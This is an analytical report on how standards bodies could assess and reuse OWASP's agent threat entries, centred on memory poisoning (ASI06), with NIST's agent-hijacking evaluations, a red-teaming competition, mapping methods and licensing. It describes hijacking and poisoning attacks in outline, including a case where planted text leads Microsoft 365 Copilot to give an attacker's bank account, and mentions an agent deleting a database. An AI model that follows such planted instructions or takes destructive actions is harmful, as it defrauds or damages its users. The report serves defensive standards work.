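The security company ReversingLabs reports that OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents for its 2026 list for LLM applications, drawing on public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The team built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which (86%) had enough detail. According to the news site Cyber Security News, the final ranking weighted a vote of practitioners at roughly 75% and the incident data at 25%.

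With those weights, votes can easily outweigh recorded incidents. If each risk is scored from 0 to 1 on both measures, a risk with full marks from the voters and no incidents scores 0.75. A risk with 0.6 from the voters and the most incidents scores 0.6 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.70, so it ranks lower.

Prompt injection is a similar case. It ranked first in OWASP's top ten but would not have made the list on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, and some injections may also be recorded only by their result, such as a data leak. But a working group could defend almost any threat's ranking this way when the data contradicts it, so a standards body should ask for evidence that could test the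 explanation, such as counts of blocked attempts from companies that monitor their agents.

Expert judgement is most useful for finding threats that no database covers yet and for estimating how bad the consequences could be. Experts are less reliable on how often attacks happen, because each sees a small and unusual set of systems, and people who read the same blog posts tend to remember the same attacks.

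A single incident proves that something can happen. To estimate how often it happens, a reviewer needs to know how many systems were exposed and for how long. Three incidents would be alarming among 300 agents but might not be among 3 million. Raw counts are also a poor guide to severity, because a leaked test file and a deleted customer database each count once. NIST or MITRE can reasonably use OWASP's Top 10 for agents to decide what to examine first, but should not copy its order into a risk score.

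### What independent testing adds

Testing can show how easily an attack works against a particular system. In January 2025, NIST's AI centre published an evaluation of agent hijacking, which OWASP lists as Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01). The results are out of date because the model tested was an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the design is still worth copying.

NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests that used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent was working on an ordinary task for its user when it came across text meant to make it do something harmful instead. The attack counted as successful if the agent completed the harmful task.

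The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. NIST's staff and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on a random set of user tasks in the workspace setting. They tested these attacks on tasks they had held back, so the attacks could not succeed merely by fitting the examples. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time. They also worked in the other three settings, which the team had not used to develop them.

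A vendor that had tested only the old attacks could have truthfully reported an attack success rate of 11% and still left its customers badly misinformed. A success rate in a threat entry therefore means little unless the entry also includes who attacked, how long they tried and whether they tailored the attack to the system.

Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. NIST tested attacks that tried to make an agent carry out five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average, and with 25 attempts the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so the agent must have resisted some of the attacks fairly consistently. NIST's breakdown by task shows the same unevenness, which the average hides.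 Running a malicious script was both highly successful and highly damaging, and that finding is more useful to a risk assessor than the 57% average.

About a year later, NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a much larger test, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they hijacked every model at least once. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold.

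The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers took part in the analysis, so the study was not wholly independent of the companies whose models it tested. However, every model failed, which is hard to attribute to favouritism and gives a standards body strong grounds to treat ASI01 as a general problem rather than a defect in one product.

These results give much less support to ASI06. In NIST's evaluation, the agent read the hostile text and acted on it within one task, so the success rates don't show whether a planted memory lasts into a later session. To test ASI06 in the same way, an evaluator would plant hostile content in one session, start a new one with an ordinary request and count how often the old content changes what the agent does. The evaluator would also need to report separately how often the content is stored and how often it later affects the agent, because different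 defences act on each.

### What expert review can miss

SIKE shows how much a long expert review can overlook. It was a candidate for a US standard for exchanging encryption keys, designed to resist quantum computers. Its designers submitted it to NIST in late 2017, and it survived more than four years of review. In mid-2022, Castryck and Decru showed how to recover its secret keys in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. Their program broke SIKEp434, the version with the smallest keys, in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer. SIKE's designers publicly acknowledged that it is insecure. Companies had tried SIKE in experiments, but it had not become a standard.

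SIKE's reviewers had a harder job than reviewers of threat entries, so the comparison has limits. They had to show that no practical attack existed, which failed searches cannot prove. A threat entry's reviewer needs to show only that an attack exists, and one repeatable demonstration is enough. If an outsider reproduced the ASI06 attack, that would be stronger evidence for the entry than years of comments.

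Reviewers of a mitigation are in the same position as SIKE's reviewers. OWASP's recommendation to validate content before an agent stores it implies that validation will stop most hostile content. Experts who find the advice sensible have not shown that it will. Cryptographers had an exact design to attack and an exact security level to disprove, but most mitigations in threat lists specify neither, so nobody can refute them cleanly.

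A standards body can commission an attack on a safeguard instead of waiting for one. Before the safeguard becomes normative, the body could set a fixed budget for trying to break it and publish the result. If a thorough search for weaknesses cost $100,000, that would be expensive for a single threat entry but cheap compared with a bad requirement that thousands of companies have to follow. A failed attempt would still prove little, but readers would know how much effort went into it.

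### Distinctness and scope

To test whether an entry is distinct, a reviewer searches the framework for the mechanism as well as the name. ATLAS already had "AI Agent Context Poisoning" about ten weeks before OWASP released ASI06. That technique has two narrower versions, one for stored memories and one for a long conversation thread. ATLAS also has separate techniques for poisoning the documents that an AI system searches, for changing an agent's configuration files, and for instructions that take effect on a later trigger.

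ASI06 therefore spans several of MITRE's techniques. MemoryTrap alone involves at least two, because the hostile content reached both the agent's memory and its settings. It could also be an example of a supply-chain attack, since it began with a software package.

ASI06 is not new to OWASP either. A September 2025 draft in OWASP's public files links it to "Memory Poisoning", the first threat in the group's older taxonomy.

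The gradual drift that PointGuard AI describes, in which no single false memory is bad enough to attract attention, might be new to MITRE. A reviewer could ask OWASP to demonstrate that part on its own. The rest of ASI06 fails the distinctness test for ATLAS, which mostly affects how MITRE should use it, for example by mapping it to existing techniques. The whole entry could still be new to a framework that doesn't cover agents' memory.

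Scope also depends on the framework. NIST's January request covered only agents that can change something outside themselves. That includes a coding agent with a poisoned memory, since it can change files and run programs, but not a staff-handbook chatbot that only repeats a falsified policy it has retrieved. ASI06 appears to cover both.

MITRE's scope is wider. It labels each ATLAS technique with the kinds of system it affects, and it labels memory poisoning for both generative AI and agentic AI. With similar labels, a standards body can include a threat that also affects other systems without implying that every example involves an agent. A body with a narrower remit, as in NIST's request, would keep the coding agent example and leave out the chatbot.

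### A mitigation that an assessor can check

A mitigation passes if the reviewer can write down what an assessor would do and what result would count as a failure. PointGuard AI, which sells products for this purpose, lists five defences against ASI06, and some would be much easier for an assessor to check than others.

| Defence | A possible check | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate memory by user and customer | Store a marked fact as one user and ask for it as another | Little |
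| Let unverified entries expire | Add an entry and look for it after the deadline | A stated deadline |
| Score entries by where they came from | Trace a sample of memories back to their sources | A rule for turning a source into a score |
| Have a person review high-risk uses of memory | Compare the approval log with the agent's actions | A definition of "high-risk" |
| Validate content before storing it | Submit hostile entries and count how many get in | A good set of hostile entries, and a pass mark |

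Separating memory is the best candidate for a control, though it only limits how far a false memory can spread. Validation addresses the threat more directly but is the hardest to check. OWASP has a free validation tool, Agent Memory Guard, whose developer selected 40 test attacks by hand, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*. Forty attacks give a developer a useful start but are too few to certify a defence. If a defence stopped all 40, and they were a random sample of real attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Real attackers also look for whatever gets through instead of choosing at random, as NIST's staff did when they raised their success rate from 11% to 81%.

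Anthropic's fix for MemoryTrap suggests a more exact control, which forbids the system from placing stored memories among its most trusted instructions. An assessor can check this by reading the assembled prompt. This control would not stop every false memory from misleading a model, and OWASP's article describes the fix only as the right one for the path that Cisco found.

MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, offers little help so far. It connects attacks to defences through "artifacts", the digital objects such as files that both involve, but its page on *AI Agent Context Poisoning* has none defined. A standards body that wants checkable mitigations for ASI06 will therefore have to write much of the detail itself.

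### Known authorship, and text drafted by AI

ASI06's authorship is well documented. One of its leads has written publicly about it, and OWASP's files contain an early draft with reviewers' remarks. One reviewer asks for a sentence connecting the entry to each of OWASP's other frameworks. An outsider could not tell from the published list alone where such a connection came from.

MemoryTrap comes from the employer of the ASI06 entry's co-lead, so it is not independent confirmation of the entry, though Anthropic's fix and the work on Gemini reduce this concern.

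AI tools complicate this test, since a fluent and well-organised entry no longer shows that a knowledgeable person spent time on it. Some Cloud Security Alliance research notes carry a statement that they were AI-assisted and had no official review. The Alliance deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers may still assume from its name that its experts vouch for the text, and a citation in a NIST document would make the misunderstanding worse. A body that cites such a note should repeat the disclosure beside the citation.

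A disclosure of AI use is more useful when it says which parts of the work AI helped with. Gudur, whom Help Net Security's article identifies as the developer of Agent Memory Guard, used GitHub Copilot for routine code, draft search patterns and some documentation, but designed the defence and chose the test attacks without it. A reviewer who knows this can check the search patterns most closely.

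AI involvement is no reason to reject an entry. Cryptographers accepted the attack on SIKE because they could check the mathematics and run the program themselves. By the same standard, if a stranger can follow a threat entry's steps and get the same result, it matters little who or what wrote the first draft. A named person should vouch for any entry that has no steps.

For AI-drafted text, the reviewer should open every reference and look up every identifier, because language models can invent both. The reviewer should also check when any entry was written. For example, a statement that ATLAS has no category for attackers moving from one system to another was correct until 27 October 2025, when MITRE created the Lateral Movement category.

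Established datasets need the same check. In MITRE's July data, the entry on using stolen web session cookies links to the technique for stealing them as AML.T0103, but that technique's own record is numbered AML.T0113. A standards body that copied the link without checking it would pass on the mistake.

### Checking that two reviewers agree

By these tests, ASI06 is sound enough to use once somebody narrows its definition and writes at least one exact control. Another reviewer might reasonably disagree, perhaps declining the entry because it overlaps with ATLAS. If verdicts depend heavily on the reviewer, the working groups that submit entries will notice and will have good reason to complain.

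A standards body can measure this by having two people judge the same entries without consulting each other. The simplest measure is the share of entries on which they agree, but some agreement would occur even if both were guessing. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

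Here is a hypothetical example. Reviewers A and B each sort 40 threat entries into "sound", "needs work" and "unsound".

| | B: sound | B: needs work | B: unsound | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: sound** | 13 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| **A: needs work** | 2 | 11 | 1 | 14 |
| **A: unsound** | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| **B's total** | 16 | 16 | 8 | 40 |

They agree on 13 + 11 + 6 = 30 entries, so the observed agreement is 30/40 = 0.75.

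Chance agreement comes from the totals. Each reviewer calls 40% of entries sound, so two people guessing at those rates would both say "sound" for 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 of them. The same sum gives 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14 for "needs work" and 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 for "unsound". Together these make 0.35, and so:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.62

A widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement, but its cut-offs are conventions. The estimate is also rough because it is based on only 40 entries. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.82, so the reviewers' agreement could be only moderate.

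The ten disagreements are more informative than the score. The body should first discuss the two in which one reviewer called an entry sound and the other called it unsound. Ordinary kappa gives these the same weight as a disagreement between "sound" and "needs work", but weighted kappa can give them more.

The body can also calculate kappa for each of the six tests. If the reviewers agree on scope and authorship but not on whether a mitigation is checkable, the instructions for that test probably need rewriting, and more training on the other tests would be wasted.

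Kappa can mislead when nearly every entry gets the same verdict. If both reviewers call 90% of entries sound, chance agreement is 0.82, and an observed agreement of 0.85 gives a kappa of only 0.17. The body should publish the full table along with the score. Two reviewers can also agree because both relied on the same vendor's account of an attack, and a high kappa then shows only that they read it the same way.

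## Choosing between adopting, adapting, mapping, citing and declining

Once reviewers have judged a threat entry sound, the standards body can adopt, adapt, map, cite or decline it. These options differ in how much work they take and how much control the body keeps.

| Form of use | What the body does | Main cost | What it controls afterwards | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Takes the entry with its meaning and wording essentially unchanged | Permission to copy, then upkeep of a second copy | Its own copy, but not the source's next edition | The entry fits, and the framework has nothing on the subject |
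| Adapt | Rewrites, splits, merges or narrows the entry | More staff time than any other option | The whole text | The threat is real, but the entry has the wrong shape for the framework |
| Map | Leaves both texts alone and records how their items relate | Expert comparison, repeated when either text changes | The record of the relation | The framework already covers much of the threat |
| Cite | Names the source without taking its text or stating a relation | Very little | Only the choice of source and version | The source has useful detail that the framework need not hold |
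| Decline | Leaves the entry out and records why | A short written reason | Its whole framework, including any gap | The entry fails a test and the submitter has not fixed it |

Adopting another organisation's text saves a standards body from writing its own, but the copy can become outdated when the original changes. MITRE's defence catalogue, D3FEND, reproduces the ATLAS definition of AI Agent Context Poisoning. D3FEND's copy has the phrase "prompting the an LLM", where ATLAS has "prompting the LLM", probably because somebody corrected the original later. The error is harmless, but the two versions differ even though both catalogues belong to MITRE. A standards body that copies another organisation's text could miss more important changes.

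A standards body that cites a source can still write its own description. In July 2026 MITRE added a technique to ATLAS in which a poisoned tool returns hostile instructions along with its results. The record cites an OWASP page on tool poisoning and an OWASP cheat sheet. Readers can see where to find more, but not whether OWASP's idea of tool poisoning is wider or narrower than MITRE's.

A standards body can also combine these options. If it adapts an entry, it should usually map the new version back to the original, because readers who know the threat by its OWASP number will otherwise assume the two are the same.

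### Five questions, in order

1. **Is the entry sound?** If not, the body declines it or puts it on a watch list.
2. **Does the framework already cover it?** If the framework covers the whole threat, the body maps or cites the entry. If it covers part, the body maps that part and takes only the rest to the next question.
3. **Does the wording fit?** If the entry already has the form that the framework needs, such as a technique or a checkable control, the body can consider adopting it. Otherwise it adapts it.
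4. **May the body reuse the text?** If the licence rules out the intended use, the body asks for permission or writes its own description and cites the source.
5. **Will anyone maintain the source?** Maps and citations lose their value when a source goes stale. If the working group has stopped work, the body should hold the text itself or cite an archived version.

A standards body should assess the material's soundness and coverage first, because doing so settles many cases without legal advice. It should then resolve the licence question before drafting, because an editor who has rewritten OWASP's entry line by line will find it hard to argue later that the result is an independent description.

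The right choice for an entry can differ between frameworks. OWASP's entry on memory and context poisoning (ASI06) is sound once narrowed, and ATLAS already covers most of it, so MITRE can stop at the second question and map the entry to ATLAS. The exception is gradual drift, which belongs on a watch list until someone demonstrates it.

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls, so the description of the threat doesn't fit its format. One mitigation, the rule that a system must not place stored memories among its most trusted instructions, could become a control, but NIST would have to adapt it, perhaps in one of its overlays for agents. An ISO committee writing an annex that has nothing on agent memory might want to adopt the whole entry, which it could do only if the licence allowed it.

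There are good signs that OWASP is maintaining ASI06. The entry's co-lead wrote about it for OWASP in May 2026, and OWASP's wider project was still publishing new guides in November. OWASP could still change the entry's number or meaning in the next edition, so a standards body that intends to rely on it should ask OWASP whether it plans to keep both.

### How NIST's mapping method works

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's mapping method in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (IR 8477). They wrote it because many mappings record only that two items are related. If a table links a standard's "Identity Governance" control to NIST's account management control, readers cannot tell whether the two are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap. Readers still have to study both documents, so the table saves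 them little work.

The method starts with a written use case. It covers who will use the mapping and why, what types of item it compares, in which direction it runs, and how exhaustive it is. The mapper then picks a style of relationship:

- A **concept crosswalk** records only that two items are related.
- A **supportive mapping** records how one item helps to achieve another, for example as one possible way of doing it, as a necessary part or as a prerequisite.
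- A **set theory mapping** records how much content two items share.
- A **structural mapping** records parents and children in a hierarchy.

Set theory mappings use five relations. Two items are equal if they have the same content. Item A is a subset of item B if B contains everything in A and more, and a superset of B if A contains everything in B and more. The items intersect if they share some content and each also has content of its own. They have no relationship if they share nothing.

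Each relation also needs a rationale stating what the mapper compared, because the same two items can be related differently depending on the type of comparison. The comparison can be syntactic (of the wording), semantic (of the meaning) or functional (of the results of carrying the items out). Scarfone and colleagues give an example from two NIST frameworks. Both have an item on managing identities and credentials, with almost identical wording, except that one has "users" where the other has "individuals". The items only intersect syntactically, but they are semantically equal if the two words mean the same thing in their documents.

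Mappings to NIST's own publications can go into a public catalogue, the Online Informative References (OLIR). The submission rules in NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024) add an optional strength score from 0 to 10:

| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Equal | 10 |
| Subset, superset or intersection, much more alike than different | 7 to 9 |
| Subset, superset or intersection, about as alike as different | 4 to 6 |
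| Subset, superset or intersection, much more different than alike | 1 to 3 |
| No relationship | 0 |

NIST prescribes no way of estimating the score, so two experts could reasonably choose 4 and 6 for the same pair. The score applies only to documents at a similar level of detail, and for others the mapper enters "N/A".

Mappers should also write out the direction of each relation in words. NIST's rules define a relation as a comparison of the outside document with NIST's, but a published example in Scarfone and colleagues' report seems to compare NIST's document with the outside one. A reader who gets the direction wrong will mistake a subset for a superset.

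Anyone who signs the participation agreement can submit a mapping, including people who did not write the document they are mapping. The submitter, whom NIST calls the developer, fills in a template and posts the result on a public website. NIST screens it for completeness and accuracy and opens a 30-day public review. The developer then has 30 days to answer comments. If the mapping needs no further round, NIST lists it as final.

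A security vendor could therefore place a mapping of OWASP's list in NIST's catalogue without OWASP's involvement. The agreement forbids developers from presenting this as a NIST endorsement, but a customer may not know that. Anyone who relies on a mapping in the catalogue should check who made it.

SP 800-53 has more than a thousand controls and control enhancements, so comparing each one with OWASP's ten entries would mean checking over 10,000 pairs. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships, and having other experts review a sample before the mapper does the rest.

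### ASI06 mapped to ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy

MITRE's record for AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) lists no references, so it contains no official link to ASI06. The official ATLAS data do include a structural relation, in which Memory and Thread are narrower versions of that technique. The set relations and scores in the next table are unofficial and illustrate how NIST's method would apply.

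In this use case, a security team organises its tests by ATLAS technique and wants to know how much of ASI06 those tests cover. The comparison is semantic, is limited to agents, and uses the narrower definition of ASI06, which requires the hostile content to persist into a separate task or session.

| Item | How ASI06 relates to it | Score | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | Intersects with | 5 | MITRE includes attacks that last for only one conversation. ASI06 includes poisoned documents and settings, which MITRE lists elsewhere. |
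| Its narrower version, Memory | Superset of | 7 | ASI06 also covers stored content other than memories. |
| Its narrower version, Thread | Intersects with | 3 | ASI06 applies only when a thread continues into another session. |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | Intersects with | 4 | A poisoned database may affect a single task and leave nothing in the agent system. |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | Intersects with | 3 | An attacker can also change settings just to switch off a safeguard. |
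| Indirect prompt injection, in NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Intersects with | 4 | Many injections act at once and leave nothing behind. An attacker with access to a memory store can also poison it directly. |

The last row uses the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning because its successor is still a draft. Hamin et al. (2026) published that draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in November. Its item numbers and definitions may change before the final version, and a mapping to the draft would have to change with them. One co-author, Apostol Vassilev, also advised OWASP on its list for agents. He is well placed to check such a mapping, but the two texts are not fully independent because he contributed to both.

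Five of the six relations are intersections, which is a warning sign. Scarfone and colleagues recommend set relations mainly for documents whose items are mostly equal, subsets or supersets. The difficulty here is that ASI06 combines several mechanisms. NIST advises developers to split an item that has more than one main topic, and splitting ASI06 works well:

- **False memories** would be roughly equal to MITRE's Memory, as long as the mapping covers only agents.
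- **Poisoned documents that the agent reaches through a tool and reuses in later tasks** would be a subset of AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning.
- **Hostile instructions saved in the agent's settings** would be a subset of Modify AI Agent Configuration.

The security team can now see from each row which tests to run. The split is also useful feedback for OWASP, which could adopt it in its next edition.

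### ASI06 mapped to security controls

Set relations do not work between a threat and a control, because a control is not a broader or narrower version of a threat. Supportive relations do not fit either, because they describe how one item helps to achieve another, whereas a control is meant to counter a threat such as memory poisoning. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which has no way to map the components of a technology to catalogued threats and countermeasures.

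Mapping the mitigations is more informative than using a crosswalk, which would record only that ASI06 is related to access control. These three relations are again illustrations. The last column gives the lowest of NIST's three baselines (for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems) that includes the control.

| Mitigation for ASI06 | Control in SP 800-53 | Relation | Lowest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
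| Separate memory by user and customer | AC-3, Access Enforcement | Supports (example of) | Low |
| Keep stored memories out of the most trusted instructions | AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement | Supports (example of) | Moderate |
| Validate content before storing it | SI-10, Information Input Validation | Supports (example of) | Moderate |

"Example of" means that an organisation could meet the control in another way. A company can satisfy AC-3 by restricting access to its files and databases without considering what its agents keep in memory. The mapping therefore helps an engineer find where memory separation belongs in the catalogue, but an auditor should not treat a pass on AC-3 as evidence of protection against ASI06.

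An organisation that applied only the low baseline would have neither AC-4 nor SI-10, so NIST would have to add those controls before adjusting them for agents.

### What an overlap loses when it becomes an equality

ASI06 and AML.T0080 have nearly the same name, but ASI06 includes attacks that AML.T0080 does not, so recording them as equal in a mapping would be a mistake. Suppose a buyer has 20 tests for ASI06: nine plant false memories, two use long threads, six poison documents and three alter settings. A product that detects everything MITRE lists under AML.T0080 passes the first 11 tests, or 55%, and fails the other nine. If the mapping lists the two entries as equal, the vendor can still advertise full coverage of ASI06 and cite the mapping as proof.

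The error also spreads when people chain mappings. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, but this doesn't hold for intersections. Suppose A contains cases 1 and 2, B contains cases 2 and 3, and C contains cases 3 and 4. A intersects B, and B intersects C, but A and C have no cases in common. Someone who records both intersections as equalities will conclude that A and C are the same.

Software can make this worse. Scarfone and colleagues provide rules for automatically converting set relations into supportive ones, under which "equal" becomes "equivalent". The rules leave out intersections, because knowing that two items overlap is not enough to tell how they are related. An expert has to look at those pairs again, or the software can reduce them to a plain crosswalk. If a mapper wrongly enters "equal" for a pair that only overlaps, the software converts it to "equivalent" without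 that expert check.

### Copyright and licences

Copyright protects the wording of a threat entry but not the idea of the threat, so MITRE needs nobody's permission to describe memory poisoning in its own words. A mapping that uses only item numbers and short titles is unlikely to raise copyright problems. OLIR's template has an optional field for the outside document's text, which NIST tells developers to leave empty if copyright or a licence restricts that text. Licence terms matter most when a standards body adopts or adapts material.

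| Source | Usual terms | Copying an entry unchanged | Publishing a rewritten entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP documents | Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 | Allowed, with credit | Allowed, with credit and under the same or a compatible licence |
| MITRE's ATLAS data | Apache License 2.0 | Allowed, with the licence and notices | Allowed, with a note of the changes |
| Cloud Security Alliance papers | The Alliance's own notice | Needs permission, apart from fair-use quotation | Needs permission |
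| Text by US federal employees | No copyright in the United States | Allowed | Allowed |

OWASP's share-alike condition affects adaptation more than adoption. Editors can reproduce an OWASP entry in a box, credit it and leave the rest of the document under its own terms. If they rewrite the entry, the new version is an adaptation and must carry OWASP's licence or a compatible one. Apache 2.0 is not on Creative Commons' list of compatible licences, so MITRE could not simply rewrite OWASP's text and release it under that licence with the rest of ATLAS. ISO, which sells its standards and restricts copying, would have a similar problem. Both could ask the copyright holders for separate permission, which is easier if the working group has kept track of who wrote what.

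A standards body should check the licence in the exact document it wants to use. OWASP slides hosted by NIST are marked "CC4.0 Licensed", without identifying which of the six Creative Commons 4.0 licences applies. Two of those licences forbid sharing adaptations.

The standard notice in Cloud Security Alliance papers limits readers to personal, non-commercial use and forbids them to alter or redistribute the text. It allows quotation under US fair-use rules, with credit. Most standards bodies can therefore only map to the papers or cite them. The Alliance offers some of its material on other terms, so it may be worth asking for permission to adopt or adapt a paper.

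The US copyright exemption for government work covers only what federal employees produce as part of their jobs, and it applies only within the United States, so not everything NIST publishes is in the public domain. The draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning has two co-authors from NIST and others from Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute, so its legal position may be less simple than that of a report by NIST staff alone. MITRE's employees do not work for the government, so MITRE can hold copyright even in work that the government paid for. Permission to copy ATLAS does not cover D3FEND, which has its own terms of use.

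### Patents

A licence to copy a description does not necessarily cover the method it describes. The Creative Commons licence that OWASP uses expressly excludes patents, while Apache 2.0 includes a limited patent licence from contributors. A threat entry raises little patent risk, since describing an attack does not infringe a patent. The risk arises when a standards body requires a vendor's patented mitigation.

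NIST deals with this by calling for patent claims in its drafts. In October, NIST (2026) asked patent holders, in a draft security handbook for executives, to come forward if following the guidance would require using their inventions.

The patent notice in the report on mapping, for example, discloses that at least one patent holder gave NIST a letter of assurance. The notice does not name the holder or describe the claim. In such a letter, the holder either disclaims holding any essential patent or promises to negotiate licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, with or without royalties. NIST takes no position on whether the claim is valid.

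Patent holders have no duty to answer these calls, and NIST had not searched for patents itself, so a lack of responses is weak evidence that no patents apply. A body that plans to require a submitted mitigation should ask the submitter and the submitter's employer directly about patents before the text becomes normative.

### Declining an entry

A standards body has good reason to decline an entry that fails the tests of evidence or scope, or that only duplicates its framework. It can also decline an entry whose terms rule out every useful form of reuse, if the idea is not worth writing up afresh. An entry written by a vendor needs closer checking, but vendor authorship alone does not justify declining it. If the body's staff would have organised the subject differently, they can map the entry to their framework instead of declining it.

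The record of a refusal can be short. For the part of ASI06 on gradual drift, ATLAS's editors might write this:

| Field | Illustrative record |
|---|---|
| Entry and version | ASI06, the part on gradual memory drift, in OWASP's December 2025 list |
| Decision | Deferred |
| Reason | No demonstration separate from ordinary memory poisoning |
| What would change the decision | A repeatable test in which no single stored item is enough to mislead the agent |
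| Decided by, and date | A named editor, with the date |
| Next review | When OWASP publishes a new edition, or after 12 months |

The fourth field is the most valuable to the working group, because its members can use it to decide what to do next. It also protects the standards body from the charge that it keeps changing its requirements. "Deferred" should mean that a specific piece of evidence would reopen the case. If the threat is out of scope and will stay there, the body should use "declined" instead.

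Publishing these records may make companies hesitate to submit material, because a refusal could embarrass them and a vague public reason can look like a verdict on a product. The body could withhold the submitter's name if the submitter asks. It should still publish something, since other groups will otherwise send the same entry again.

A framework's editors could borrow some procedures from OLIR. When NIST removes a withdrawn mapping, it normally leaves an entry in the catalogue showing that the mapping existed. If NIST plans to end a developer's participation, it gives ten business days' notice, and the developer has five business days to appeal with evidence. The editors could offer the same right to appeal to anyone whose entry they decline.

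### When a framework cites every list

Citing every list leaves each reader to reconcile them. A standards body may still be tempted to do it because it is quick and avoids refusing anyone.

A company that builds its risk register from such a framework could enter memory poisoning three times, from OWASP's agent list, OWASP's older threat taxonomy and ATLAS. OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications might add a fourth entry, since its "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" covers some of the same attacks on stored documents. If the company scores each entry 8 out of 10 and adds up the scores, memory poisoning gets 32 points and ranks above a risk that scores 10 but appears in only one list. Accidents such as Replit's deletion of a database could be ranked too low for this reason.

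The lists can also give conflicting advice. PointGuard AI's summary of ASI06 recommends human review of high-risk uses of memory, while the OpenID Foundation's subgroup warned NIST against asking people for too many approvals. If a framework cites both without comment, an engineer won't know how often to ask for approval.

A better approach is to choose one list as the main reference for each subject and map the others to it, noting where their advice differs. ATLAS is a reasonable choice for memory poisoning because its techniques are narrower than OWASP's entries and have evidence ratings. OWASP's list is the better starting point for harm that occurs without an attacker, which is outside ATLAS's scope.

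## How MITRE took company-contributed attack techniques into ATLAS

The ATLAS technique for memory poisoning, AML.T0080, came out of MITRE's work with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity contributed to 31 ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique) in three batches between March 2025 and January 2026. MITRE and Zenity both announced the additions, and MITRE's data include a creation date for each one, so outsiders can follow this case more closely than most.

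### From submission to release

A contributor can propose a technique, a mitigation, a case study or a broader change to ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter credit the current submission process to Secure AI, a project in which companies work with MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense.

According to the README reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*, the ATLAS website checks each uploaded case study against a schema that specifies the fields it must contain. This check catches badly formed files, but it can't show whether the attack described ever worked.

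ATLAS requires modest evidence. A technique that has worked only in research qualifies for the lowest maturity level, but a purely hypothetical attack does not qualify for any level.

MITRE's staff decide whether a proposed technique should have its own entry and which tactic it serves. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as Persistence (keeping a foothold) or Exfiltration (getting data out). Each new technique receives a number like AML.T0080, and its sub-techniques add a suffix, such as AML.T0080.000 for Memory. Case studies and mitigations are numbered separately.

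ATLAS technique numbers can change. AI Era's *MITRE ATLAS* reports that MITRE added a technique called "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" in February 2026. The July data from MITRE (2026) have no AML.T0104 and cover poisoned agent tools in a new sub-technique, AML.T0115.002. MITRE seems to have merged the old entry into a broader one on publishing poisoned AI components.

When MITRE prepares a release, its scripts generate a single data file from source files, and automated tests check the data. The ATLAS website uses that file, which anyone can download from the public code repository.

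### Zenity's three batches

Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* explains that Zenity launched an open-source catalogue of attacks in October 2024 and based it on ATLAS. The catalogue's entries were therefore already in the form of techniques, which made them suitable for ATLAS. OWASP's ASI06, by contrast, has to be split before it matches ATLAS well.

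| Batch | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case study from Zenity | Creation date in MITRE's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 8 | 4 | Payment fraud through Microsoft 365 Copilot | 12 March 2025 |
| Autumn 2025 | 7 | 7 | None | 30 September 2025 |
| January 2026 | 5 | 0 | SesameOp | 25 November and 24 December 2025 |

Zenity counted four sub-techniques in its first announcement but named only three. The fourth is probably System Prompt, which has the same creation date and parent technique as the other three.

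The case study in the first batch concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details. An outside attacker has planted text that makes Copilot reply with the attacker's account number and refer to a legitimate-looking file, so the employee sends the money to the attacker. Zenity presents this as a possible attack and doesn't name a victim.

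The attack relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a store of documents and gives the model the passages it finds. MITRE and Zenity broke the attack into eight techniques, which MITRE's data now place under five tactics:

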